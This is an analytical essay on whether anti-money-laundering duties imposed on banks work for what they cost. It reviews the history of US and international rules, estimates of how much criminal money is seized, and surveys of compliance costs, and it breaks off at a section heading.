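# Does making banks police money laundering work for what it costs? The evidence, and what it implies for compute providers

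## What banks are required to do, and what the system is for

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, describes three stages in its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. The offender secretly puts the money into the financial system (placement), moves it between accounts until the trail is hard to follow (layering), and then gets it back through transactions that look legitimate (integration).

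Police see little of this as it happens, while banks hold the records. Governments have therefore turned to deputization, which means requiring private firms, under threat of penalty, to detect, report or block wrongdoing by their customers. The laws and duties that do this for criminal money are called anti-money laundering (AML). Their record is long, which makes it relevant to recent proposals that cloud companies should police AI development.

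### How governments enlisted the banks

US rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records, identify people who make large cash transactions, and file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash transaction above $10,000. Banks don't have to judge whether to file a CTR, because the amount alone triggers it. Congress made money laundering itself a federal crime only in 1986, when it also outlawed structuring, which means arranging cash transactions to avoid a CTR.

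A 1992 law went further and introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must send to the authorities when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. Banks now had to form an opinion about their own customers. Both kinds of report go to FinCEN, which the Treasury set up in 1990. FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national agency that receives such reports. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis traces the idea of reporting mere suspicion to Switzerland in the 1970s, in a post about the article *Collaborative Gatekeepers*. In the article itself, Gadinis and Mangels (2016) use newly released archives to argue that the financial industry embraced the wider duties instead of fighting them.

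The international part of the system began in July 1989, when G7 leaders meeting in Paris created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Its first members were the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries, according to FinCEN. The FATF sets AML standards, called Recommendations, and grades countries on them through peer reviews called mutual evaluations. It cannot pass laws, but it can put pressure on countries because a bad grade makes foreign banks wary of a country's banks and companies.

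After the attacks of September 2001, Congress extended AML programmes to financial institutions of every kind. Casinos, securities brokers, currency dealers, mutual funds and mortgage companies all became subject to SAR filing requirements between 2002 and 2012, according to a FinCEN timeline. The number of reports has also grown. Gadinis estimated that institutions filed over 1.5 million SARs a year in the mid-2010s. For 2025, two members of Congress cited about 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs in a letter summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). The CTR threshold is still at its 1970 level, but FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that the Treasury may raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

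### One payment, from the account to the court

Suppose a man named Cole sets up an American company, Harbour Tile, which sells no tiles. He emails a building firm a false invoice, and the firm pays 60,000 dollars into Harbour Tile's account. The next day Cole wires 45,000 dollars to a trading company abroad and withdraws 12,000 in cash, leaving 3,000 in the account.

The bank had its first chance to stop Cole when he opened the account. Know your customer (KYC) rules require it to verify a customer's identity and, if the customer is a company, to identify the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls the company. American banks have had to identify beneficial owners since 2018. They do this largely on their own, because the Treasury has abolished the separate requirement that US companies report their owners to FinCEN (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting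 Requirements*). Cole used his real name and had no criminal record, so he passed.

When Cole orders the wire, software compares the recipient's name with government sanctions lists of people and companies the bank may not deal with. If the name matched, the bank would hold the payment until an employee cleared it. The trading company isn't on any list, so the payment goes through. The cash withdrawal triggers a CTR. If Cole had withdrawn 6,000 dollars on each of two days to avoid that report, he would also have committed the crime of structuring.

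Transaction monitoring usually comes after the money has moved. The bank's software searches account records for unusual patterns, such as a large sum that enters a new account and leaves within a day. It then raises an alert, which an employee must review. He looks at the account history, finds no sign of a tile business and passes the case to the compliance department. In *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the FFIEC, the joint council of US bank regulators, divides this work into five parts: spotting unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, filing, and watching for more. A failure in any of them can spoil the reporting. The FFIEC also tells its examiners that a bank should not set the number of alerts solely to suit the staff it has.

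The compliance department now decides whether to file a SAR. It needs suspicion, not proof, and the transaction must exceed 2,000 or 5,000 dollars depending on the circumstances, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Under guidance published by the NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions, the bank has 30 days to file after it detects grounds for a report. If the activity continues, the bank files a further report on day 150. The guidance also clarifies that a bank has no duty to document a decision not to file, a point on which uncertainty had generated much paperwork. The bank must not tell Cole about the report, but it can choose whether to close his account.

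FinCEN stores the suspicious activity report (SAR) in a database that investigators can search, and no rule obliges anyone to act on it. In the Netherlands, by contrast, banks report transactions that are merely unusual, and the country's financial intelligence unit decides which of them to declare suspicious and release to investigators.

Suppose the building firm goes to the police. A detective searches the database, finds the SAR, and learns who controls Harbour Tile and where the wire went. A prosecutor persuades a judge to freeze the account. Cole is convicted, and the court confiscates the 3,000 dollars he left in it. The cash is gone, and the authorities can't recover the 45,000 dollars unless a foreign government helps.

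| Step | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The bank, under KYC rules | The bank; customers in time and documents |
| Sanctions screening | The government picks the names; the bank judges each match | The bank |
| Transaction monitoring and alerts | The bank sets the software; examiners criticise it | The bank |
| Employee review | The bank's staff | The bank |
| SAR | The compliance department | The bank |
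| Storage and analysis | The FIU | Taxpayers |
| Investigation | Police and prosecutors | Taxpayers |
| Freezing | A judge, at a prosecutor's request | Taxpayers; the account holder loses use of the money |
| Confiscation | A court | Taxpayers, less whatever the government keeps |

Until it files a SAR, the bank makes nearly all the decisions and bears nearly all the expense, which is why Esmé Bosma's *Banks as Security Actors* describes banks as private security actors. The government gets each additional report without paying anyone to write it. The bank earns nothing from a useful report but risks a penalty for failing to file one, and penalties can be large enough to affect hiring. JPMorgan took on 8,000 compliance employees in 2014 alone, which Gadinis attributes to a $2.6 billion penalty for failing to spot Bernard Madoff's fraud.

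### Four aims and their measures

Cole's case ends with a conviction. The government has 3,000 dollars, and the victim may never get back the other 57,000. Whether the system worked depends on its purpose, and its supporters give four different ones.

The system is supposed to recover criminal money. The interception rate measures this by dividing the criminal money that the authorities seize or confiscate in a period by the estimated criminal proceeds of that period. For Cole the rate is 3,000 divided by 60,000, or 5 per cent, and for whole countries it is also small.

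The system is supposed to produce evidence. Measuring whether it does would mean counting how often investigators use the reports and, though this is harder, estimating how many convictions would have failed without them. The detective might have traced Harbour Tile from the building firm's own payment records, in which case the SAR did little more than save time. American data are weak even on the simpler question of results. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that federal agencies track the convictions and forfeitures from their illicit finance cases separately, so no comprehensive figures exist for the government as a whole.

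Keeping criminals out of the financial system is a separate aim, and a bank can achieve it without any conviction or confiscation. Success could be measured by how easily criminals can open accounts, or by the fees professional launderers charge, which good controls should raise. Cole's bank failed at first by letting him open an account, but it may have succeeded later if it closed the account and other banks turned him away.

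The most ambitious aim is to prevent the crimes that generate the money, such as fraud and drug sales. The right measure is how much crime there is compared with how much there would have been without the system, but nobody can observe the latter. Bank records are a poor substitute because a single bank can't distinguish deterrence from displacement. When a suspicious customer stops coming, the offender may have been deterred from the crime by the expectation of being caught or losing the money, or the money may have been displaced to other channels, places or methods with no fall in crime.

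Congress did not give these aims equal standing. The Bank Secrecy Act's declaration of purpose, reproduced on the official site govinfo, begins with reports that are "highly useful" to investigators and intelligence agencies, then turns to programmes at financial institutions to prevent laundering and terrorist financing. Later clauses, in FindLaw's text of *31 U.S.C. § 5311*, add protecting the financial system from criminal abuse and catching launderers. Congress does not mention recovering criminal proceeds or reducing theft or drug dealing. Yet critics regularly judge the whole system by its interception rate, and officials reply by citing successful prosecutions, which are evidence about a different aim.

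*Money Laundering*, an early review by the criminologist Michael Levi and the economist Peter Reuter (2006), shows that the answer depends on which effect is measured. It concluded that the controls help to prosecute some offenders who would otherwise escape, though fewer than advocates had expected. Recovering money had become easier, but the sums were very small compared with criminal income. The available data weakly suggested that the controls had no major effect on crime itself. Levi and Reuter found little beyond anecdote about laundering methods and prices.

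### When a gatekeeper does better than the police

The standard theory of such arrangements comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*. Kraakman asked when the law should penalise someone who neither commits a wrong nor chiefly profits from it, but could have prevented it. He was interested in private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation: the accountant who will not sign, or the lawyer who will not draft. He called their exposure gatekeeper liability. His four conditions for imposing it, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, come to this:

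1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can practicably impose on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Private firms lack sufficient reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, because a firm that must be suspicious of its customers becomes harder for all of them to deal with.

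Banks clearly meet the second condition. A bank has every reason to stop a fraud against itself, but Cole's fraud costs it nothing, and a launderer with a large balance is a profitable customer. The third condition is much harder to meet, because the bank must be both able and willing to act, and Cole must have nowhere else to go. One careless bank, or a channel outside the banks, can undo the work of the others. The fourth depends on how closely crime resembles ordinary business. Money also passes quickly through the accounts of estate agents and payroll firms, and each lawful payment that resembles Cole's adds to the cost of finding his.

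Filing a SAR, however, does not withhold anything from the customer. Zittrain, following Kraakman, distinguishes bouncers, who refuse to deal with people they think are bad, from chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship, and whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. A bank acts as a bouncer when it turns down an account, somewhat as a chaperone when it monitors one, and as a whistleblower when it files a SAR, usually after the payment has gone through. A SAR therefore prevents misconduct only if an official acts on it, so whether this part of the system meets Kraakman's third condition depends on the police as well as the bank.

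Gadinis and Mangels nevertheless think that reporting is the better design. They argue that because ordinary gatekeeper rules punish a firm for knowingly or negligently assisting a client's fraud, firms take care not to find out about it. A duty to report suspicion removes the benefit of ignorance. A firm can also become suspicious early, before it has invested much in the client, and even if it sees only part of the client's dealings. It can leave reporting to compliance staff whose careers do not depend on that client.

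Gadinis acknowledges the objection that firms might flood the authorities with incomplete reports that nobody could follow up. He replies that over a hundred review teams from different agencies meet weekly or monthly to go through the reports, which have helped in cases of tax evasion, mortgage fraud and insider trading. This is evidence that the reports are used, but banks still have an incentive to send too many. They will report when in doubt because they risk a fine for missing a required report but no penalty for sending an unnecessary one.

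## How much criminal money is seized

Published interception rates, meaning the share of estimated criminal proceeds that the authorities take, range from under 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each author counts as money taken and as proceeds. Some authors count money that has been seized or frozen, which stops the owner from using it during a case, while others count only money that a court has permanently confiscated.

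### How the UN arrived at 0.2 per cent

The most quoted estimate of the share of criminal money seized, 0.2 per cent, comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) reached it mainly by averaging other people's estimates.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) began by estimating the total proceeds of crime. National estimates for six industrialised countries, scaled up to the whole world, gave 3.5 per cent of world GDP. Global estimates by ten authors averaged 3.6 per cent. Combining the two sets gave 3.6 per cent, or $2.1 trillion in 2009. The total excludes tax evasion, according to the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011).

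They then assumed that criminals launder about 70 per cent of these proceeds, which gave roughly 2.5 per cent of GDP for each of the two estimates. Averaging these with an updated FATF figure of 2.4 per cent and a figure of 3.6 per cent from Raymond Baker, a writer on illicit finance, they arrived at 2.7 per cent, or $1.6 trillion. However, almost two thirds of Baker's total is money that companies move by misstating prices in trade, often to avoid tax or customs duty. The laundering figure therefore includes money that the proceeds figure omits. Including only the criminal part of Baker's estimate in the average lowers the laundering total to about $1.25 trillion.

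Pietschmann and Walker also made a narrower estimate for transnational organised crime, such as trafficking in drugs, people and counterfeit goods. They put its proceeds at $870 billion in 2009 and estimated that about $580 billion of this could enter the financial system. These two figures exclude most fraud, theft and burglary.

For the numerator they used data from the US State Department, which showed seizures of $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering. The money came from 38 of the 62 countries examined, and over 80 per cent of it from North America. Dividing $3.1 billion by the $1.6 trillion laundered gives 0.19 per cent, which they rounded to 0.2. The other denominators give different rates:

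| Denominator, 2009 | Amount | Rate if $3.1 billion is seized |
|---|---|---|
| All criminal proceeds | $2.1 trillion | 0.15% |
| All laundered money (the UN's choice) | $1.6 trillion | 0.19% |
| Proceeds of transnational organised crime | $870 billion | 0.36% |
| Organised-crime money available for laundering | $580 billion | 0.53% |

People often apply the 0.2 per cent seizure rate to the wrong total. *Criminals may have laundered almost 3% of global GDP*, a news report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, gives it as the share of money from drug trafficking and other transnational organised crime that is seized. Dividing the seized money by that total would give a rate nearly twice as high, but some of the seized money presumably came from frauds that the total omits, so the two figures would not be comparable.

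The $3.1 billion is also incomplete, because it leaves out any seizures in countries that published no figure, while the $1.6 trillion includes criminal money from those countries.

### Europol's 1.1 per cent

The main European figures come from Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016). Europol, the EU's police agency, surveyed the national offices that trace criminal assets and estimated that between 2010 and 2014 EU countries froze about €2.4 billion a year and finally confiscated about €1.2 billion a year. It then divided both sums by €110 billion, which the Italian research centre Transcrime had estimated to be the yearly revenue of illicit markets in the EU. By this measure, EU countries froze 2.2 per cent of the revenue and confiscated 1.1 per cent, and Europol concluded that criminals keep 98.9 per cent of their profits.

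Europol's rates are well above the UN's mainly because Europol used a smaller estimate of criminal proceeds. Its figure of €110 billion is just 0.9 per cent of the EU's GDP, whereas the UN put criminal proceeds at 3.6 per cent of the world's. With the UN's percentage, Europol's confiscation rate would be about 0.25 per cent. Europol attributed the difference to having divided by all illicit proceeds, while the UN divided only by the laundered part. This can't be the reason, because dividing by the larger amount would make Europol's rates lower.

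Europol's seizure figures are no firmer. Only 21 offices gave figures for frozen assets and 15 for confiscated ones. To be conservative, Europol dropped the highest and lowest values, averaged the rest and scaled the result up to the EU by GDP. Yet in every year the highest office alone reported between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion in frozen assets, more than Europol's estimate of €2.4 billion for the entire EU. Europol had some reason for caution, since some of the data covered everything an office was holding, not just what it had taken that year. But if even the lowest of those figures, €4.4 billion, was all frozen within one year, the EU's freezing rate was at least 4 per cent.

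Later sources give similar figures. The European Commission repeated Europol's in 2020 (Wahl, 2020, *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime*), and the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) quoted a confiscation rate of about 2 per cent. The latest official estimate is in a working paper by Cyprus, which held the presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*, the estimate is that organised crime earns at least €139 billion a year and that the confiscation rate is below 2 per cent. This is consistent with Europol's 1.1 per cent, so it is not evidence of progress.

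### Pol's estimate of under 0.1 per cent

The lowest well-known estimate comes from Ronald Pol, a former lawyer who wrote a doctoral thesis on AML policy. In the 2018 journal article *Uncomfortable truths?*, Pol used the interception rate as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Pol later explained in *Ron Pol details his research* that national rates ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 per cent. New Zealand's rate was the highest, but it was overstated because the country's estimate of criminal income left out important kinds of crime.

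In the abstract of *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Pol estimated that authorities intercept less than 0.1 per cent of criminal funds worldwide and that compliance costs are over a hundred times the sums recovered. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) puts the amount intercepted at about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion, or 0.1 per cent. Pol also warned that the data are poorly validated and that the findings "cannot be definitive".

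The warning is justified. According to Pol's own account of the 2018 study, US forfeitures came to between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion in 2014, more than the $3 billion that Pol later gave for the whole world. Criminals were thought to make $364 billion in the United States from financial crime and drugs, which puts the American rate at about 1.2 per cent. The global figure of 0.1 per cent is therefore probably too low, and so is the UN's 0.2 per cent, which rests on a similar sum for worldwide seizures.

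### What the seizure figures count

These rates don't show how much the banks contributed, because they include money that police seized without a bank's report, such as a suitcase of cash found in a drug dealer's flat. A lot of drug money never reaches an American bank. Pietschmann and Walker cite official estimates that Mexican and Colombian groups smuggle between $18 billion and $39 billion a year out of the United States in cash. Neither they nor Europol separated the seizures that began with a bank's report from the rest. The rates therefore overstate what banks recover by an unknown amount.

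The confiscation rate is too low in other ways. Europol found that some countries return a significant amount of seized property to victims before trial, and this property never appears in the confiscation statistics. If the police had frozen Cole's 60,000 dollars on the day it arrived and a judge had sent it all back to the building firm, the confiscation rate would be zero despite the best possible outcome.

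Some asset recovery offices also leave out civil cases, in which a court can take property without convicting anyone. Prosecutors can bring tax charges over unexplained wealth, as Levi and Reuter mention, but if the offender then pays the overdue tax, the money will usually count as tax revenue and not as a seizure. The rate also doesn't measure prevention, because when a bank turns a criminal away, there is nothing to seize.

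Researchers have also disagreed about what to count as money seized. For the United States in 2001, Reuter and the economist Edwin Truman counted restitution and fines, which came to $665 million, against about $300 billion laundered. Pietschmann and Walker report this as 0.4 per cent, but $665 million is about 0.2 per cent of $300 billion.

The rate also depends on whether it counts frozen or confiscated money. Europol's confiscation rate is about half its freezing rate, but this is only a rough guide to how much frozen money courts finally confiscate, because Europol did not follow individual assets from one stage to the other. Confiscation usually comes three to six years after freezing, so the money confiscated in 2014 mostly belonged to older cases, and fewer offices reported on confiscation than on freezing. The gap also includes money that went to victims, value that property lost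 during the case, and property whose criminal origin prosecutors couldn't prove. The UN's 0.2 per cent counts seizures, so a rate based on final confiscations would be lower.

### What criminals earn

Estimates of total criminal money are less reliable than figures for the amount seized, because criminals don't report their income. The FATF made one of the first global estimates, for 1988. It put drug sales in the United States and Europe at $124 billion, judged that $85 billion of this was available for laundering, and assumed that drugs made up a quarter of all criminal income. This gave a laundering total of 2 per cent of world GDP. The Dutch criminologist Petrus van Duyne objected in *Money-Laundering: Estimates in Fog* that the method relied on the questionable assumption that police intercept 10 per cent of the drug trade. Because the total depends on a guessed interception rate, it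 is a poor basis for calculating the share of criminal money seized.

A second figure came from Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund. In a 1998 speech to the FATF, he said that 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP was probably the consensus range, but that the IMF could not guarantee its accuracy. Pietschmann and Walker note that the range lacks supporting material. It is still in use. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) gives the amount laundered each year as $800 billion to $2 trillion. Those sums are 2 and 5 per cent of $40 trillion, but the world economy had already reached $58 trillion by 2009.

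Between 1996 and 2000 the FATF tried to make its estimate more scientific, with help from the main international bodies and experts. Peter Reuter, who worked on the final study, conceded that the attempt had failed for lack of data.

The different methods also give very different estimates. One economist compared the amount of cash in circulation with the amount the lawful economy should need, and concluded that the American drug trade used about $5 billion in cash in 1984. Later estimates, based on what users spend, put the trade at $64 billion in 2000. Another method looks for laundering in the trade of goods by flagging the highest and lowest 5 per cent of prices, so it always flags a tenth of trade as suspicious, however much laundering there is.

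Averaging such estimates doesn't make them reliable. The ten-author average in the UN report includes an estimate of 9.5 per cent of world GDP by John Walker, who co-wrote the report. Pietschmann and Walker calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.4 per cent around the average, but because the estimates aren't independent measurements, the interval shows only how closely the estimators agreed. A later estimate by Walker, also included in the average, drew partly on the work of another author in it. The average of the national estimates is just as sensitive to a single figure. It is 2.6 per cent of GDP for the six industrialised countries, but at most 2.0 per cent without Italy, whose estimate is 7.7 per cent. Pietschmann and Walker acknowledge that the 70 per cent that criminals supposedly launder comes from a very small and biased sample, and that the literature consists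 mostly of assumptions.

Even a correct figure for criminal revenue would overstate what anyone could seize, because criminals spend part of it. Pietschmann and Walker calculate that users spent about $85 billion on cocaine in 2009, of which roughly $1 billion went to farmers. Of the $84 billion left to traffickers and dealers, only about $53 billion was available for laundering. Wholesalers could launder 92 per cent of their gross profits, but street dealers only 46 per cent, because they spent the rest on living expenses. A dealer who lives from week to week has little for a court to confiscate. Levi and Reuter describe the same problem in European court cases, where investigators may find no substantial assets because the offender doesn't own many.

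Double counting can inflate the denominator further. Cole's account received 60,000 dollars, of which 45,000 went out by wire and 12,000 in cash. Adding up the suspicious transactions would give an estimate of 117,000 dollars laundered, almost twice the proceeds of the fraud, and would lower Cole's interception rate from 5 per cent to 2.6. Estimates that add wholesale drug sales to retail sales also double count, since the retail price already includes the wholesale price.

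### Whether the totals are worth having

In a chapter of the *Research handbook on money laundering*, Reuter doubts that estimates of the volume of laundering are "either feasible or useful". No one has systematic data on the income from each kind of crime, and even less is known about the share that offenders launder. A better total would not help governments much either. They built the AML system to reduce crime, fight corruption and protect the banks, and the size of the flow doesn't show which measures do that. Reuter accepts that the existing figures indicate an order of magnitude, which is enough to show that the problem deserves attention.

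Van Duyne was harsher, suggesting that a company with accounts as inaccurate as the FATF's data would soon get a visit from the Serious Fraud Office, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes*. But the panel also heard a practical argument for doing such research, that refuting silly numbers often takes careful ones. Ferwerda, an economist at Utrecht University, reviewed the criticism of laundering totals and concluded that researchers should still try to estimate them.

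This dispute matters less for the interception rate than one might expect. Even if the UN's laundering total is double the true figure and its seizure total is a third of the true figure, the rate is still only about 1.2 per cent. The authorities recover a small part of criminal income, but the data are not good enough to show whether that part is growing, or whether one country does better than another.

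### Why 0.2 per cent of the money is not 0.2 per cent of the criminals

The interception rate of 0.2 per cent is the share of criminal money confiscated, which can be much lower than an offender's chance of being caught. Suppose 1,000 offenders make 100,000 dollars each in a year, or 100 million in all. The police catch 100 of them, and the courts confiscate an average of 2,000 dollars from each person caught. The interception rate is 0.2 per cent, although one offender in ten has been caught. Someone who runs that risk every year for ten years has about a 65 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

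The two numbers can also change independently, since one very large confiscation raises the rate for a whole country without putting any other criminal at greater risk. The rate also doesn't count prison. Cole kept or passed on 95 per cent of the money, but he was also convicted, which may well matter more to him. Even Pol accepts that the effect on the individual criminals whom the controls identify "truly is significant", but argues that there are too few of them to make a difference to crime as a whole.

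### The comparison with drugs

Pietschmann and Walker compared their 0.2 per cent seizure rate for criminal money with the rates for drugs. Authorities seize more than 20 per cent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 per cent of its cocaine. They asked whether launderers were so much smarter than traffickers or whether something was wrong with the control system. They concluded that countries were probably failing to apply existing rules.

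The comparison is unfair because cocaine is easier to seize than money. Cocaine is illegal almost everywhere, but an officer who finds money still has to show where it came from. Traffickers also have to move cocaine physically from the Andes to its buyers, and officers can stop it at any border on the way, whereas criminals can wire money across those borders or spend it in the country where they made it.

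The drug figures also measure quantity, not value. Criminals lose the full value of seized cash, but cocaine is worth little at the start of its journey. Farmers received about $1 billion for a crop that sold for $85 billion on the street. Traffickers who lose 40 per cent of their cocaine can therefore lose far less than 40 per cent of their income, particularly if the police seize it early, and they can ship more to make up for it.

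These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, which is at least a hundredfold. Even New Zealand's 3.3 per cent is far below the seizure rate for opiates. Authorities seem to seize a much smaller share of drug money than of drugs. But that is weak evidence against the banks in particular, because they have no power to confiscate the money they find, as customs officers do with drugs.

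## What compliance costs and who pays

People who argue about AML often put the global cost of compliance at $274 billion a year. Watson, who heads a company that sells AML software, presents the figure as current in *Compliance-first AI*, but it is an estimate for 2022 by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity checks and screening tools to banks. LexisNexis has since published a lower total. Its surveys include some work that banks would do without AML law and leave out most of the costs to anyone else.

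### What counts as a cost

The cost of an AML rule to a bank is the extra money the bank spends because of it. This is hard to separate from other spending because banks would do some of the same checks without the rule. When Cole opened the account for Harbour Tile, his bank would have wanted his name and address even without KYC rules, if only so it could collect an overdraft. Banks would also look for fraud anyway, because they often bear the loss. A total that includes every identity check and fraud check therefore overstates what the law costs.

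Compliance also burdens people outside the bank. Taxpayers fund the FIU, the bank examiners and the police. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) starts from the question of whether taxpayers get value for that money. Customers spend time finding documents, and some can't get an account. Everyone gives up some privacy. Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out that the harm to civil liberties is often hard to see, and that the American system has grown in aims and scope with little public debate.

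Fines cost the bank money, but they move it from shareholders to the government without using up anyone's labour. According to the GAO, the US government assessed about $5.2 billion in penalties for AML violations between January 2009 and December 2015.

The two main kinds of evidence on cost are the LexisNexis surveys and a 2020 study in which the GAO measured spending at 11 American banks. They cover different things:

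| Cost | LexisNexis surveys | GAO study |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff and software | Yes | Yes |
| Identity checks on new customers | Yes | Yes |
| Sanctions screening | Yes | No |
| Fraud checks on new customers | Yes, in the UK survey | No |
| Government spending | No | No |
| Customers' time, refused accounts, lost privacy | No | No |

### Where the hundreds of billions come from

LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Study* (2021) estimated that compliance cost financial firms $213.9 billion in 2020. The company surveyed 1,015 people who oversee compliance at banks, investment firms, asset managers and insurers. It grouped the firms by type and size, multiplied each group's average spending by the number of such firms in the country, and adjusted for firms with more than one compliance operation.

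This method multiplies any error in a group's average by the number of firms in the group. If the firms surveyed in one group report average spending of $2 million and the country has 5,000 firms of that size, the estimate for the group is $10 billion, and an error of $1 million in the average changes it by $5 billion. The groups are also broad. One includes every firm with assets below $1 billion, yet two small American credit unions in that range spent only about $14,000 and $16,000 on compliance in 2018, according to the GAO. If the survey respondents work for the larger firms in a group, the total will be much too high.

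Some of the results are hard to believe. LexisNexis put Germany's costs at $57.1 billion and those of the United States at $35.2 billion, although the American economy is several times larger and the United States had more financial institutions than any other country in the study. The regional figures add up to $217.3 billion, but the published total is $213.9 billion. The difference equals the $3.4 billion for the Middle East, which a note lists as included. The "global" total also omits institutions in China and Japan, which would have raised it.

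The totals don't form a usable series either. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) estimated $206.1 billion for 2023, from 1,181 respondents. That is a quarter less than its $274 billion estimate for the year before, yet the company reported in the same press release that costs had risen at nearly all institutions. The regional comparisons in the release imply about $61 billion for the United States and Canada and $85 billion for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The 2020 figures were $42 billion for North America and $157 billion for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. European banks surely did not halve their compliance spending in three years, so the change must come mostly from how the surveys were done.

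The figures are respondents' estimates rather than audited costs. For the 2022 edition on the United States and Canada, LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2022) asked 150 people about the year from May 2021 to May 2022. The consultancy Forrester ran the 2023 survey, with 160 respondents from the two countries (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2024). LexisNexis paid for the work and sells products that promise to cut the cost of compliance. According to the summary of Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance*, firms can keep growing while they comply if they have "the right technologies and partnerships". The estimates may still be accurate, but neither company had much reason to prefer low ones.

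### The British total

The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues in *Debanked* (2024) that AML rules cost UK banks £34 billion a year, twice what the country spends on policing all other crimes. That figure matches the LexisNexis estimate for 2022, which covers other financial firms as well as banks. The newest estimate, in LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance 2024* (2024), is £38.3 billion for 2023.

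Oxford Economics, a consultancy, produced the figure from a survey of 254 people. It assigned a cost of £6.8 million to each of 750 medium-sized firms and £130 million to each of 255 large ones. The large firms therefore account for about 87 per cent of the total, so its accuracy depends mainly on the £130 million estimate.

There are several reasons to doubt the £130 million figure. The 2023 survey answers varied too much to use directly, so Oxford Economics took the ratio of cost to assets from the 2022 survey and raised it by the growth that firms reported. It also had to match survey firms, grouped by the assets they manage, to official statistics that group firms by revenue, so it assumed that revenue is 25 per cent of assets. The typical large firm in the calculation manages £30 billion, so it would have revenue of £7.5 billion. The 255 large firms in the official statistics would then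 take in £1.9 trillion, or around 70 per cent of British GDP. The survey's large firms are therefore probably not the same kind of firm as those 255.

The use of medians, by contrast, may make the estimate too low. LexisNexis Risk Solutions said of an earlier British estimate, £28.7 billion, that the median keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the result. But a total is the mean multiplied by the number of firms, and if a few banks spend far more than the rest, the median leaves out much of their spending. The mean can't simply replace it, however, because the 2024 publication gives an average of £188 million per firm, which would come to £189 billion for all 1,005 firms.

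The British survey at least lists what it counts. Fraud checks on new customers make up 11.5 per cent of the total and identity checks 15.4 per cent. Removing the fraud checks lowers the total from £38.3 billion to £33.9 billion, and removing both lowers it to £28 billion. Removing all the identity checks subtracts too much, since KYC rules require more than a bank would ask for on its own. The cost of the law to these firms should therefore lie between £28 billion and £33.9 billion, if the total is otherwise correct.

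### What the GAO measured

The GAO estimated what each of the 11 banks in its study spent in 2018 on the staff time, software and outside contractors needed for each legal requirement. The estimates included the time of tellers and branch managers, which would not appear in a compliance department's budget, but not office space or the depreciation of computer systems.

Among the banks the GAO studied, total compliance costs ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. They came to about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and 0.6 per cent at the three largest. In LexisNexis's survey, American firms with at least $10 billion in assets reported average costs of $20.5 million in 2020, close to what the GAO found at its two largest banks. The survey answers from individual American firms may therefore be reasonable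 even if the national totals are not.

Checking and monitoring customers made up the largest share of compliance costs, 29 per cent on average, followed by reporting at 28 per cent. Running the compliance programme, including training and independent testing, accounted for 18 per cent, and software and general contractors for 17 per cent. The shares varied widely between banks, with customer checks making up from 15 to 59 per cent of a bank's compliance costs.

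Checking a new account cost the banks $15 on average. Staff needed about half an hour for a personal account and over an hour for a business account, where they often had to identify the beneficial owners. A CTR cost about $7. The cost per SAR varied far more, from $309 at a community bank that mostly reported structuring to $17,773 at another that filed only two reports, each taking about 80 hours. Writing and filing SARs accounted for just 7 per cent of spending on reporting suspicious activity. Most of the rest went on monitoring accounts and investigating alerts, most of which did not lead to a report.

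These unit costs give a rough idea of where banks could save money. At $7 each, the 21.5 million CTRs filed in 2025 would have cost about $150 million. The two largest banks in the GAO's study spent $499 and $1,325 per SAR. At those rates, the 4.8 million SARs would have cost between $2.4 billion and $6.4 billion. FinCEN calculated that doubling the CTR threshold would have removed 65 per cent of the CTRs filed in 2018. A similar cut now would save banks only about $100 million a year, far less than they spend looking for suspicious activity.

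The GAO warned that its sample can't represent all banks. It also chose banks without recent formal AML enforcement actions, which excluded those spending heavily to repair a failed programme. The two largest banks in the sample had only about 20,000 employees in training between them, whereas JPMorgan hired 8,000 compliance staff in a single year. The study is good evidence about ordinary banks but weak on the largest ones, where much of the national spending must take place.

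### Why small banks pay more

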